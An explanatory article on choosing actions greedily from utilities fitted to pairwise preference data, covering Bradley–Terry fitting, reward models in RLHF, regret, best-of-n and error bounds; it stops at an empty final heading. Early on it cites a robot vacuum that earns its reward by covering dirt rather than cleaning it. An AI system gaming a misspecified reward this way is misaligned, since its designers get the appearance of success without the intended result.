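# Greedy action selection from learned utilities and its limits as a policy derived from preference data

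## From pairwise comparisons to choosing the highest utility

Greedy action selection from learned utilities turns records of people's preferences into decisions. People say which of two options they prefer. A statistical model then assigns each option a number, its utility, chosen to fit these judgements as closely as possible. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest utility.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its standard form to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Its early uses were in sport, psychometrics and the study of voting, and its most prominent use now is in training language models. Annotators compare replies to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score replies, and developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring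 replies. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

One could instead specify the reward by hand, but it is easy to get wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. People could also give absolute scores, but comparisons are often easier to give and more reliable, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

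Wirth and colleagues also cover methods that use preference data without learning utilities. Some learn a policy directly, and others only predict which of two actions a person will prefer. A utility function is useful because it can score an option nobody has compared yet, without another question to the person. However, any error in the utilities carries over directly into the decisions.

### States, actions and the Bradley-Terry model

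A state $s$ is a situation that calls for a choice, and an action $a$ is one of the available options. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the actions are the possible replies, as in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). Each record of preference data consists of a state, two actions, and the person's preference between them.

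The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every action has a utility $u(s,a)$ and that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid s)=\frac{e^{u(s,a)}}{e^{u(s,a)}+e^{u(s,b)}}=\sigma\big(u(s,a)-u(s,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The log-odds that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ equal the utility of $a$ minus the utility of $b$. If the utilities are equal, the person is equally likely to prefer either action. The person prefers the action with higher utility 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

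Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, offer one account of the source of the randomness. Every reply has a definite utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator then picks the reply with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, with a slightly different curve in place of $\sigma$.

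The formula is restrictive because giving each action one number forces the actions into a single order. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2025 textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, gives a counterexample about pizza. One group of voters ranks pepperoni over mushroom over Hawaiian, another ranks mushroom over Hawaiian over pepperoni, and a third ranks Hawaiian over pepperoni over mushroom. If the groups are the same size, two-thirds of voters prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two-thirds prefer mushroom to Hawaiian, and two-thirds prefer Hawaiian to pepperoni. No set of utilities can reproduce these preferences. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted utilities are all equal. If pepperoni and mushroom are compared more often than the other two pairs, pepperoni gets the highest utility, whereas extra comparisons of mushroom and Hawaiian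 would give it to mushroom, so the "best" topping depends on which pairs the annotators happened to see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the same concern, that real data may violate the model that standard practice assumes.

### Fitting the utilities

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of utilities under which the observed comparisons are most probable. If in record $i$ the action $a_i$ beat $b_i$ in state $s_i$, the estimate is

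$$\hat u=\arg\max_u\ \sum_i \ln \sigma\big(u(s_i,a_i)-u(s_i,b_i)\big).$$

This is logistic regression on differences, and it is also the usual training objective of a reward model.

A separate free number for each reply would be hopeless for language models. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the same formula. On a public leaderboard, where whole language models are the players, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical reward-model dataset each reply meets one other reply, once, so $N$ replies come with only $N/2$ comparisons. The fit works at all because the utility is a function of features, and a comparison between two replies therefore bears on every reply that resembles them. The simplest version is linear,

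$$u(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and reply and $\theta$ is a list of weights. Zhu and colleagues take $\phi$ to be what a pre-trained language model computes just before its last layer.

The estimate does not always exist. If an action has won every comparison it took part in, raising its utility always makes the data slightly more probable, so no finite value is best. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite estimate exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the actions into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Fang and colleagues list the usual fixes, which are to penalise large utilities or to put a prior on them.

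### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the utility of every reply to one prompt does not change any predicted probability, because the 5 cancels in the difference. The same holds for any constant $c(s)$, which can differ between states. Comparisons within a state therefore determine only the differences between utilities in that state. Definite values require a convention, such as making the utilities sum to zero or setting the utility of a chosen action to 0.

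A reward model's score of 3 for a reply about cooking and 1 for a reply about tax do not show that the cooking reply is better. The network puts both scores on one scale, but if annotators only compared replies to the same prompt, the offset between prompts comes from the network and its training, and the likelihood does not correct it. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and never reading its raw score as an absolute utility. Sun and colleagues argue for letting annotators compare replies across prompts, which would constrain these offsets.

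The unit of measurement needs a convention as well. According to the Stanford textbook, data generally identify a utility model only up to location and scale. Bradley-Terry sets the scale by fixing the amount of noise in people's judgements. A utility gap of 2.2 means that about nine judgements in ten go the same way, whether the matter is a misplaced comma or a wrong drug dose. The gap measures how consistently people prefer one action, which can differ from how much the difference matters to them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that if comparisons are the only access to utility, it is unclear whether a true numerical utility exists beyond the order it induces.

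### One state, three replies

In a simple example, a prompt has a baseline reply R and two candidate replies, A and B. Annotators compared A with R 100 times and preferred A in 80 of them. They compared B with R only 10 times and preferred B in 9. Nobody compared A with B. R has utility 0 by convention.

| Reply | Record against R | Estimated utility | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
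| R | – | 0 (by convention) | – | – |
| A | 80 wins, 20 losses | ln 4 = 1.39 | 16 | 0.25 |
| B | 9 wins, 1 loss | ln 9 = 2.20 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

The numbers come from a short calculation. For a reply with $w$ wins and $l$ losses against R, out of $n=w+l$, the log-likelihood of a utility $u$ is

$$\ell(u)=w\ln\sigma(u)+l\ln\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

Its slope is $w-n\sigma(u)$, which is zero when the predicted win rate $\sigma(u)$ equals the observed rate $w/n$. Solving for $u$ gives $\hat u=\ln(w/l)$. Since A and B were each compared only with R, the likelihood splits into one factor for A and one for B, so we can fit each utility separately.

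The standard error comes from how sharply the log-likelihood bends at its peak. The second derivative is $-n\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and its size at the estimate is the Fisher information, $n\hat p(1-\hat p)$ with $\hat p=w/n$. A sharp peak means that nearby values of $u$ explain the data much worse. For large samples the standard error is one over the square root of the information:

$$\text{SE}(\hat u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}=\sqrt{\frac1w+\frac1l}.$$

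For A the information is $100\times0.8\times0.2=16$ and the standard error is $1/4$. For B the information is $10\times0.9\times0.1=0.9$ and the standard error is 1.05. B has a tenth of the comparisons, and each provides less information, because when one option nearly always wins, it is hard to estimate how far apart the two utilities are. At a 90% win rate, B would need about 178 comparisons to match A's precision.

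An approximate 95% interval for A's utility runs from 0.90 to 1.88, which corresponds to true win rates against R between 71% and 87%. For B it runs from 0.13 to 4.26, or win rates between 53% and 99%. (With ten comparisons, the normal approximation behind B's interval is rough, but the argument here doesn't depend on the exact endpoints.) The estimated gap between B and A is 0.81, which is smaller than its standard error of 1.08. Under the model, a gap of 0.81 means B would beat A in 69% of direct comparisons, although no annotator has compared the two directly.

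B's estimate is sensitive to a single judgement. If one more annotator had preferred R, B's record would be 8 out of 10 and its utility ln 4, the same as A's. If the one annotator who preferred R had preferred B instead, B's record would be 10 out of 10 and its estimate infinite. B would also win at least 9 of 10 comparisons 38% of the time if its true win rate were 80%, the same as A's observed rate.

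The same calculation covers linear utilities. Write $x_i=\phi(s_i,a_i)-\phi(s_i,b_i)$ for the difference between the features of winner and loser in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ for the fitted probability of that outcome. The Fisher information is now a matrix,

$$I(\hat\theta)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top},$$

and the standard error of the estimated utility gap between two actions whose features differ by $x$ is $\sqrt{x^{\top}I(\hat\theta)^{-1}x}$. In the example, give A the features (1, 0), B the features (0, 1) and R the features (0, 0). The matrix then has 16 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula returns 0.25, 1.05 and, for the gap between A and B, 1.08. Zhu and colleagues prove the large-sample result that justifies this: as comparisons accumulate, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of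 the information.

The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at $p_i=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Comparisons between closely matched options are therefore the most informative, and the Stanford textbook uses this to choose which comparisons to ask for. The directions $x_i$ matter as much as the weights. If no comparison varied some feature, the data provide no information about that feature's weight, and the standard error of any gap that depends on it is unbounded.

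### The greedy policy and its regret

The greedy policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest estimated utility:

$$\hat\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \hat u(s,a).$$

In the example it picks B.

The usual yardstick for such a choice is regret, the true utility of the best action minus the true utility of the action chosen. Averaged over the states that come up, and with $u^*$ for the true utility and $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it,

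$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[u^*(s,\pi^*(s))-u^*(s,\hat\pi(s))\big].$$

Zhu and colleagues call this quantity suboptimality, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it offline regret in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. If the true utilities are 1.39 for A and 1.00 for B, the greedy choice of B has regret 0.39. If the true utilities equal the estimates, B has no regret, and choosing A would have regret 0.81. The data alone are not enough to compute the regret, because it depends on the true utilities. The per-state constants do not affect the regret, since they cancel in the difference.

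Adding $c(s)$ to every estimate in a state does not change the choice, because it shifts all of them equally. More generally, if $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then $\hat u(s,a)>\hat u(s,b)$ exactly when $g(\hat u(s,a))>g(\hat u(s,b))$, so the same action maximises both $\hat u$ and $g(\hat u)$. For example, the estimates for R, A and B are 0, 1.39 and 2.20. Their exponentials are 1, 4 and 9, their win rates against R are 50%, 80% and 90%, and Thurstone's normal curve would give 0, 0.84 and 1.28. B has the highest value in each case.

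Greedy selection still picks the best action when the learned utilities have the wrong unit, are badly calibrated or assume the wrong noise curve, as long as they rank the actions correctly. Building on this, Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it ranks replies as the true utility does. They propose training it with an ordinary classifier instead of the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

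The argmax is conveniently unaffected by increasing transformations of the utilities, but this means it ignores the size of the gap between them, which is what regret measures. The greedy policy would still pick B if B scored 1.40, or 50. It also ignores the standard error, so 9 wins in 10 comparisons and 9,000 wins in 10,000 lead to the same decision. Other rules use more of the data. A posterior mean pulls B's estimate, which rests on few comparisons, towards a prior before the ranking, and a lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error. With one standard error subtracted, B still leads A, but by less than 0.01. With two subtracted, A is clearly ahead, 0.89 to 0.09.

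### Other things that go by the name "greedy"

The greedy policy compares whole replies by estimated utility, regardless of how likely the language model is to produce them. Greedy decoding instead builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking the most probable next token at each step without using utility. It can miss the most probable reply. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.6 as a first token and then splits evenly between two continuations, while "No" has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Greedy decoding starts with "Yes" and produces a reply with probability 0.3, although the reply that starts with "No" has probability 0.4.

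A policy could instead sample options in proportion to preference. The Bradley-Terry formula describes how people choose between two options, and Luce's choice model extends it to several, with each option picked with probability proportional to $e^{u}$. Sampling this way would return R, A and B with probabilities 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, or about 7%, 29% and 64%. If the estimates were exactly right, the average utility would be 1.81, against 2.20 for always taking B. Unlike the greedy policy, this one changes with the size of the gaps between utilities.

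In the literature on learning by trial, greedy means pure exploitation. The learner always takes the action that currently looks best, and may never find a better one. The Stanford textbook presents this alongside the epsilon-greedy rule, which takes a random action a small fraction of the time. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, for a policy that takes the estimates "as is", with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty, but spreads its choices at random around a reference policy. This is a plug-in policy, which treats estimates as if they were the true utilities. Greedy in the first sense is the plug-in policy for someone who wants only to maximise utility.

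Nobody can score every possible reply to a prompt, so developers approximate the argmax. The simplest approximation is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ candidate replies from the language model and applies the greedy policy to those alone, returning the one the reward model scores highest.

### Predicting comparisons and picking the best

Developers mostly judge reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order. Accuracy is an average over pairs, while the greedy choice depends on which reply the model ranks first, so accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of that choice. For example, ten replies form 45 pairs. A reward model that orders the nine best replies correctly but ranks the worst one first gets 36 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%, and its greedy choice is the worst reply. A model that ranks the best reply first but reverses the order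 of the other nine gets 9 pairs right, an accuracy of 20%, and its greedy choice is the best reply.

Real reward models are less extreme, but tests still show a gap between pairwise accuracy and picking the best reply. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts with four replies in different styles, where the wording of the prompt made exactly one style appropriate. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best rate of ranking the right reply first was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. The right reply ranks first only if it beats all three others. If those three comparisons were independent, 70% pairwise accuracy would put the right reply first only 34% of the time, so the errors evidently cluster on some prompts. The test covers fine distinctions of style, and results should be better where one reply is plainly bad.

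Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and regret more directly. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true utility and the other nine as imperfect estimates of it. They compared each estimate's accuracy with how well a policy optimised against that estimate scored under the model treated as true. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the language model's weights. These correlations are fairly strong, but reward models of similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret.

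Other studies differ on how well reward model benchmarks predict best-of-n performance. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the rank correlation between benchmark results and best-of-n performance was 0.26 on the paper's own benchmark and 0.09 on two alternatives. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for rankings of six models, so they may rest on very few models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n performance. This result deserves more weight because the sample is larger. High accuracy on a well-built test is therefore evidence that a model's top choice will be good, but not a guarantee.

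A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which pairs the test contains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution over pairs of replies, and warns that it may mislead when the benchmark's replies differ substantially from the policy's. Wen and colleagues found that drawing test replies from the model being optimised did not consistently help, but that including more replies per prompt did, even with the total number of annotations held constant. More replies per prompt bring the test closer to the choice a greedy policy has to make.

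## What the learned utility must measure when decisions come in sequence

The greedy policy makes each choice separately. This is harmless when a language model writes one reply and the exchange ends. In a longer conversation, or when a robot crosses a room, each action affects the choices that follow. The greedy policy then works only if an action's learned utility includes those later consequences.

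### Reward, action value and advantage

In the theory of sequential decisions, an agent (the robot or program that acts) earns an immediate reward $r(s,a)$ when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount $\gamma$ ranges from 0, where only the present step counts, to 1, where all steps count equally. A discount of 1 is usable when the task eventually ends.

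Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. With $s'$ for the next state,

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big],\qquad V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. If $Q^*$ is the true utility, $-A^*$ is the regret of the action.

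Suppose an agent can go left, which pays 1 and ends the task, or right, which pays 0 and leads to a state where it can collect 5. With $\gamma=1$ the numbers are:

| Action | Immediate reward | $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Right | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that acts greedily on reward goes left and earns 1, while one that acts greedily on $Q^*$ goes right and earns 5. With discount factor $\gamma$, going right is worth $5\gamma$, so it is still better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.2.

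Greedy choice on $Q^*$ is optimal in general. The action with the highest $Q^*$ achieves $V^*(s)$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards, which it does by applying the same rule in every later state. $A^*$ leads to the same choices because it subtracts the same amount, $V^*(s)$, from the $Q^*$ value of every action in a state. Greedy choice on reward is guaranteed to be optimal only if actions do not affect later rewards or if later rewards do not count.

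### Two accounts of what people judge

Whether a fitted utility resembles $r$ or $A^*$ depends on what people had in mind when they gave their preferences. In robotics and games they usually compare two segments, which are short stretches of recorded behaviour. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each segment, a sum called the partial return. For segments $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

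$$P(\tau_1 \text{ beats } \tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} r(s,a)-\sum_{\tau_2} r(s,a)\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each segment departs from optimal behaviour. Under this regret model,

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ beats } \tau_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} A^*(s,a)-\sum_{\tau_2} A^*(s,a)\Big).$$

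The partial-return and regret models are both Bradley-Terry models, but they use different quantities as the utility. If people compare the single steps "left" and "right", the partial-return model predicts that 73% of them prefer left, because its immediate reward is 1 higher. The regret model predicts that 98% prefer right, because going left lowers the best achievable total reward by 4. A greedy policy fitted to partial-return judgements therefore goes left, however many judgements there are. Such data require an extra planning stage, in which the agent works out which sequence of actions gives the largest total reward.

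If people instead watch both options through to the end, they compare a total of 5 with a total of 1, and both models give a gap of 4. The models agree whenever two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They disagree about segments that stop before the end. For example, suppose a vehicle loses 1 for every step until it reaches its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it have the same partial return, −2, but the steps away have a regret of 4, because the vehicle wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them.

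They also treat luck differently. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the case of a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that pays either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice, by half a point on average. With a prize of 9 it would be the worse one. People who judge without error by partial return rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss in both cases, so not even unlimited comparisons of this kind would show which action to take. People who judge by regret prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose. (Random error in partial-return judgements would help, because the error rate carries information about the size of the gaps.)

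*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also tested the two models on people. Subjects learned a delivery game on a grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties and coins along the way. After excluding subjects who misunderstood the task, the study had 1,812 preferences between pairs of short paths from 50 people. The average log loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's choices a probability of roughly 54% under partial return and 57% under regret, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual judgements well.

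The regret model also produced better policies. In 100 randomly generated grid tasks, each model learned from artificial preferences that followed its own formula, and the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. This comparison shows that regret judgements would be more informative if people gave them, but it does not test which model describes people.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

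Maximum-likelihood fitting works the same way under both models and yields a function $g(s,a)$ whose sum over a segment serves as that segment's utility. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that what $g$ represents therefore depends entirely on how people judge segments. If they judge by partial return, $g$ approximates the reward. If they judge by regret, $g$ approximates $A^*$ and should be used by taking the action with the highest $g$ in each state. Developers who assume partial return instead run a reinforcement-learning algorithm on $g$, which searches for the policy with the largest total of $g$ over time.

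This extra stage does no harm when the estimate is perfect. The best action in every state has $A^*=0$ and all others are negative, so the largest total the agent can collect from any state is 0. Every possible next state therefore has the same value, so planning ahead doesn't change which action is best, and the greedy policy achieves the largest total for any discount.

Estimates, however, rarely have a maximum of exactly 0. A constant added to all values of $g$ cancels when the compared segments have equal length, as it does for single actions. Such a constant doesn't affect the greedy policy, but it can change what a policy that maximises the total of $g$ does. Suppose the example has a third action, "wait", which gives a reward of −1 and leaves the state unchanged. Its advantage is −1. If all estimates are 2 too high, waiting scores 1, and an agent that maximises the total waits forever.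 If all estimates are 5 too low, going left scores −9, while going right and collecting scores −10 in total, −5 for each action, so the agent goes left because that ends the task sooner. The greedy policy goes right in both cases.

Knox and colleagues identified this pitfall and studied it in gridworlds, tasks in which an agent moves between cells, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model. When they shifted the estimates so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, the two ways of using them performed identically in 90 small gridworlds. They advise against this shift in practice because it does damage if people actually judged by partial return. In the example, the shift would turn the rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right into 0 and −1, and the reward of 5 for collecting into 0, so left would look best.

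Their preferred remedy is to let segments run on past the end of a task, through steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. These steps give the comparisons a fixed level to refer to. In 30 random gridworlds with segments of three steps, this moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 at every dataset size, though not all the way. Without the added steps, treating the estimate as a reward worked poorly, while the greedy policy was hardly affected. (A figure caption in the paper attributes the improvement to the greedy policy instead, which conflicts with the main text and the appendix.)

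A larger experiment compared the two uses in 1,080 runs, which combined 90 gridworlds with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and judgements with or without noise. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, a simple rule about loops (paths that return to where they started) predicted the better method. If some loop has a positive total under $g$, an agent that treats $g$ as reward will circle forever, and if every loop has a negative total, it will head for an exit. Each behaviour helps or hurts depending on whether the task should end. The rule came from a detailed study of 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones, so the 73 of 75 is weaker confirmation than it looks. No one can yet predict the sign of the loop totals.

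Mistaking the estimated advantage for a reward can also speed up learning. In 100 gridworlds, an agent that learned by trial and error improved faster with the estimate as its reward than with the true reward, because the estimate immediately reflects how much an action reduces long-term return. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why methods built on partial return have worked so well. They still recommend the greedy policy, which needs no trial and error. Their experiments support that advice only for regret judgements, because the regret formula generated every preference in them.

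### TAMER

Acting greedily on a model of human judgement predates this debate. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a trainer watches an agent and gives positive or negative feedback as it acts. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the agent fits a function that predicts the feedback for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. This is the same decision rule as greedy selection from a utility learned from comparisons, although TAMER learns from ratings.

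Acting greedily on a trainer's feedback is formally short-sighted, since it amounts to setting $\gamma=0$. The justification, as *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains, is that a person watching an agent has a view of the long-term effect of its behaviour, so the feedback already covers whether an action is good in the long run. The feedback also arrives within moments, whereas a task's reward may come only at the end. However, trainers make mistakes and get tired.

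Later versions dropped the greedy rule. VI-TAMER, described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), sets the discount close to 1 and maximizes accumulated human reward. This makes sense if trainers rate only the immediate step. If their ratings already include the future, adding them up counts the future repeatedly. In the example, trainers who rated actions by $Q^*$ would give "wait" a 4, and an agent that accumulates ratings would keep waiting to collect more of them.

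### A different reading of language-model training

A conversation with a language model may last many turns, but in standard preference training developers optimise each reply as a single step, which sets the discount $\gamma$ to 0. Knox and colleagues discuss this for ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other systems of 2022 and 2023. They find no justification for ignoring later turns if the learned score is a reward. The preference data cannot justify it either, because a single step has the same partial return under every discount.

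If the score is an advantage, the best reply is the one with the highest score, whatever the discount. The developers' procedure already searches for that reply, so it needs no change. This holds even though the model writes its reply one token at a time, because that is only a way of searching for a high-scoring reply, and the user does not respond until the reply is complete.

This reading depends on annotators judging a reply by where it leaves the conversation. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and one reply asks what they mean while the other guesses. Annotators who think ahead may prefer the clarifying question, while those who rate only the text in front of them may prefer the guess. In the second case, the score is closer to an immediate reward, and the greedy policy would pursue it at the expense of later turns. Knox and colleagues argue that this reading is consistent, but they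 do not test how annotators judge conversations.

### Tests of the regret model since 2025

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to push people towards one model or the other, using the delivery game and variants of it. In one experiment, subjects saw each path's partial return (39 people), its regret (43) or neither (42), and seeing either quantity shifted their judgements towards it. Training people to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect, with ten people per group. In an unfamiliar game after the training, subjects trained on partial return still shifted towards it, but those trained on regret did not, perhaps because calculating it had tired them.

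Even so, the regret model fitted the preferences of people trained in neither quantity better than the partial-return model fitted those of people trained on partial return. This supports the earlier finding that people lean towards regret without being told to.

The wording of the question also mattered. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's answers significantly towards partial return, while asking about "better decision-making" moved them only slightly towards regret. Each group had nine people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a developer who plans to act greedily on the fitted utilities has reason to ask about the quality of decisions rather than immediate outcomes.

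Most of this evidence comes from games without chance. People might judge a segment by its rewards plus the improvement in the agent's prospects, a sum that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the change in expected return. This equals negative regret when there is no chance, but otherwise it also gives credit for luck, though its average over the possible outcomes of an action is still $A^*$. To separate the two measures, they added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and tested ten people per group. They also reworded the question in two ways, each meant to favour one model, but neither wording shifted people significantly towards that model. It is therefore still unclear whether people judge the decision or its outcome.

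Another objection, from Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, is that fitting $A^*$ treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. Suppose that after going right the recorded agent collects the 5 only one time in ten and otherwise leaves with nothing. Going right is then worth 0.5 for this agent, less than the 1 for going left. People who expect the agent to carry on as before will prefer left, and a model that assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards will wrongly rate going right as a bad move. Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the policy that generated it, and report better results in simulated robot control.

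*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) adds that people may not know what optimal behaviour is, in which case they cannot measure departures from it. The paper assumes instead that people add the rewards in a segment to a rough forecast of how the recorded policy will do afterwards. This assumption is more plausible for someone watching an unfamiliar robot. If these values are exact, choosing greedily on them does at least as well as the recorded policy, but may not be optimal. In the example, the greedy choice is to go left.

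*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) built a training method on regret and compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preferences without a separate reward model. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the regret method won 60.1% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark and DPO won 44.5%. A third method, KTO, which draws on psychological research into gains and losses, won 63.9%. KTO also led on the MATH benchmark, with 67.4% against 65.5% for the regret method and 56.7% for DPO. These results are weak evidence about human judgement, because the preference data for the conversational tests were synthetic and the preferred answer in the mathematical tests was the correct one. They show that a method derived from regret can work well, and that one with different assumptions can work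 about as well.

### How errors add up over many steps

Even if the learned utility measures the right thing, it will contain errors, and in a sequence the agent pays for them repeatedly. Suppose every estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*(s,a)$. Let $\hat a$ be the greedy action in a state and $a^*$ the best one. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat Q(s,\hat a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat Q(s,a^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

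The outer steps use the error limit, and the middle one holds because the greedy action has the highest estimate. A single greedy choice therefore falls short of the best action by at most $2\varepsilon$. This worst case can occur when the estimate for the worse action is $\varepsilon$ too high and the estimate for the best action is $\varepsilon$ too low.

The total loss from following the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ is the cost of the present choice plus the discounted loss from the next state onwards:

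$$V^*(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)=\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\hat a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')-V^{\hat\pi}(s')\big].$$

If $L$ is the largest loss from any state, this gives $L\le 2\varepsilon+\gamma L$, and so

$$L\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With errors of up to 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2 for a single decision, 2 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 20 for $\gamma=0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns at $\gamma=0.99$ lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, so every estimate must be accurate to within half a percent of the full range.

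The worst case can occur even with a single state and two actions that both lead back to it. If the actions have rewards of 0.2 and 0, and $\gamma=0.9$, their values are 2 and 1.8. Errors of 0.1 in opposite directions make both estimates 1.9, and an agent that always breaks the tie in favor of the worse action loses 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 2. Errors that vary from state to state would usually do less damage, because the agent would choose correctly in some states.

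*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) slightly tightened a bound of this type that Dimitri Bertsekas had published in 1987, and extended it to Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience. A closely related bound, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, applies to agents that estimate only $V^*$ and know the rewards and effects of their actions (*Upper bounds on policy loss*). It has a factor of $\gamma$ in the numerator because the estimates enter the choice only one step ahead, so the discount shrinks their errors. The bound for action values also applies to estimates of $A^*$. Adding the same constant to every action's estimate in a state doesn't change the greedy choice, so only the errors that remain after subtracting the best constant for each state count.

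The assumption is demanding because the limit $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every action in every state, including those that no comparison covered. A low average error on the training data does not ensure this. The derivation needs slightly less, only accurate estimates for the greedy policy's action and the best action in each state that the policy reaches. But if the greedy policy differs from the policy that generated the data, it can easily reach states missing from the data. If the example had another action that was truly worth 0 but had never been compared, and the fitted model scored it at 6, the greedy policy would take it and lose 5, however precisely the data had determined the values of left and right.

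## When the best estimate is enough for a choice

The bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ covers the worst case, in which the errors fall where they cause the greatest loss. A decision-maker may care more about a rule's average performance over all the utility functions consistent with the data. By that standard, no rule beats greedy choice if the estimates are posterior means and several other conditions hold.

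### The Bayesian argument for greedy choice

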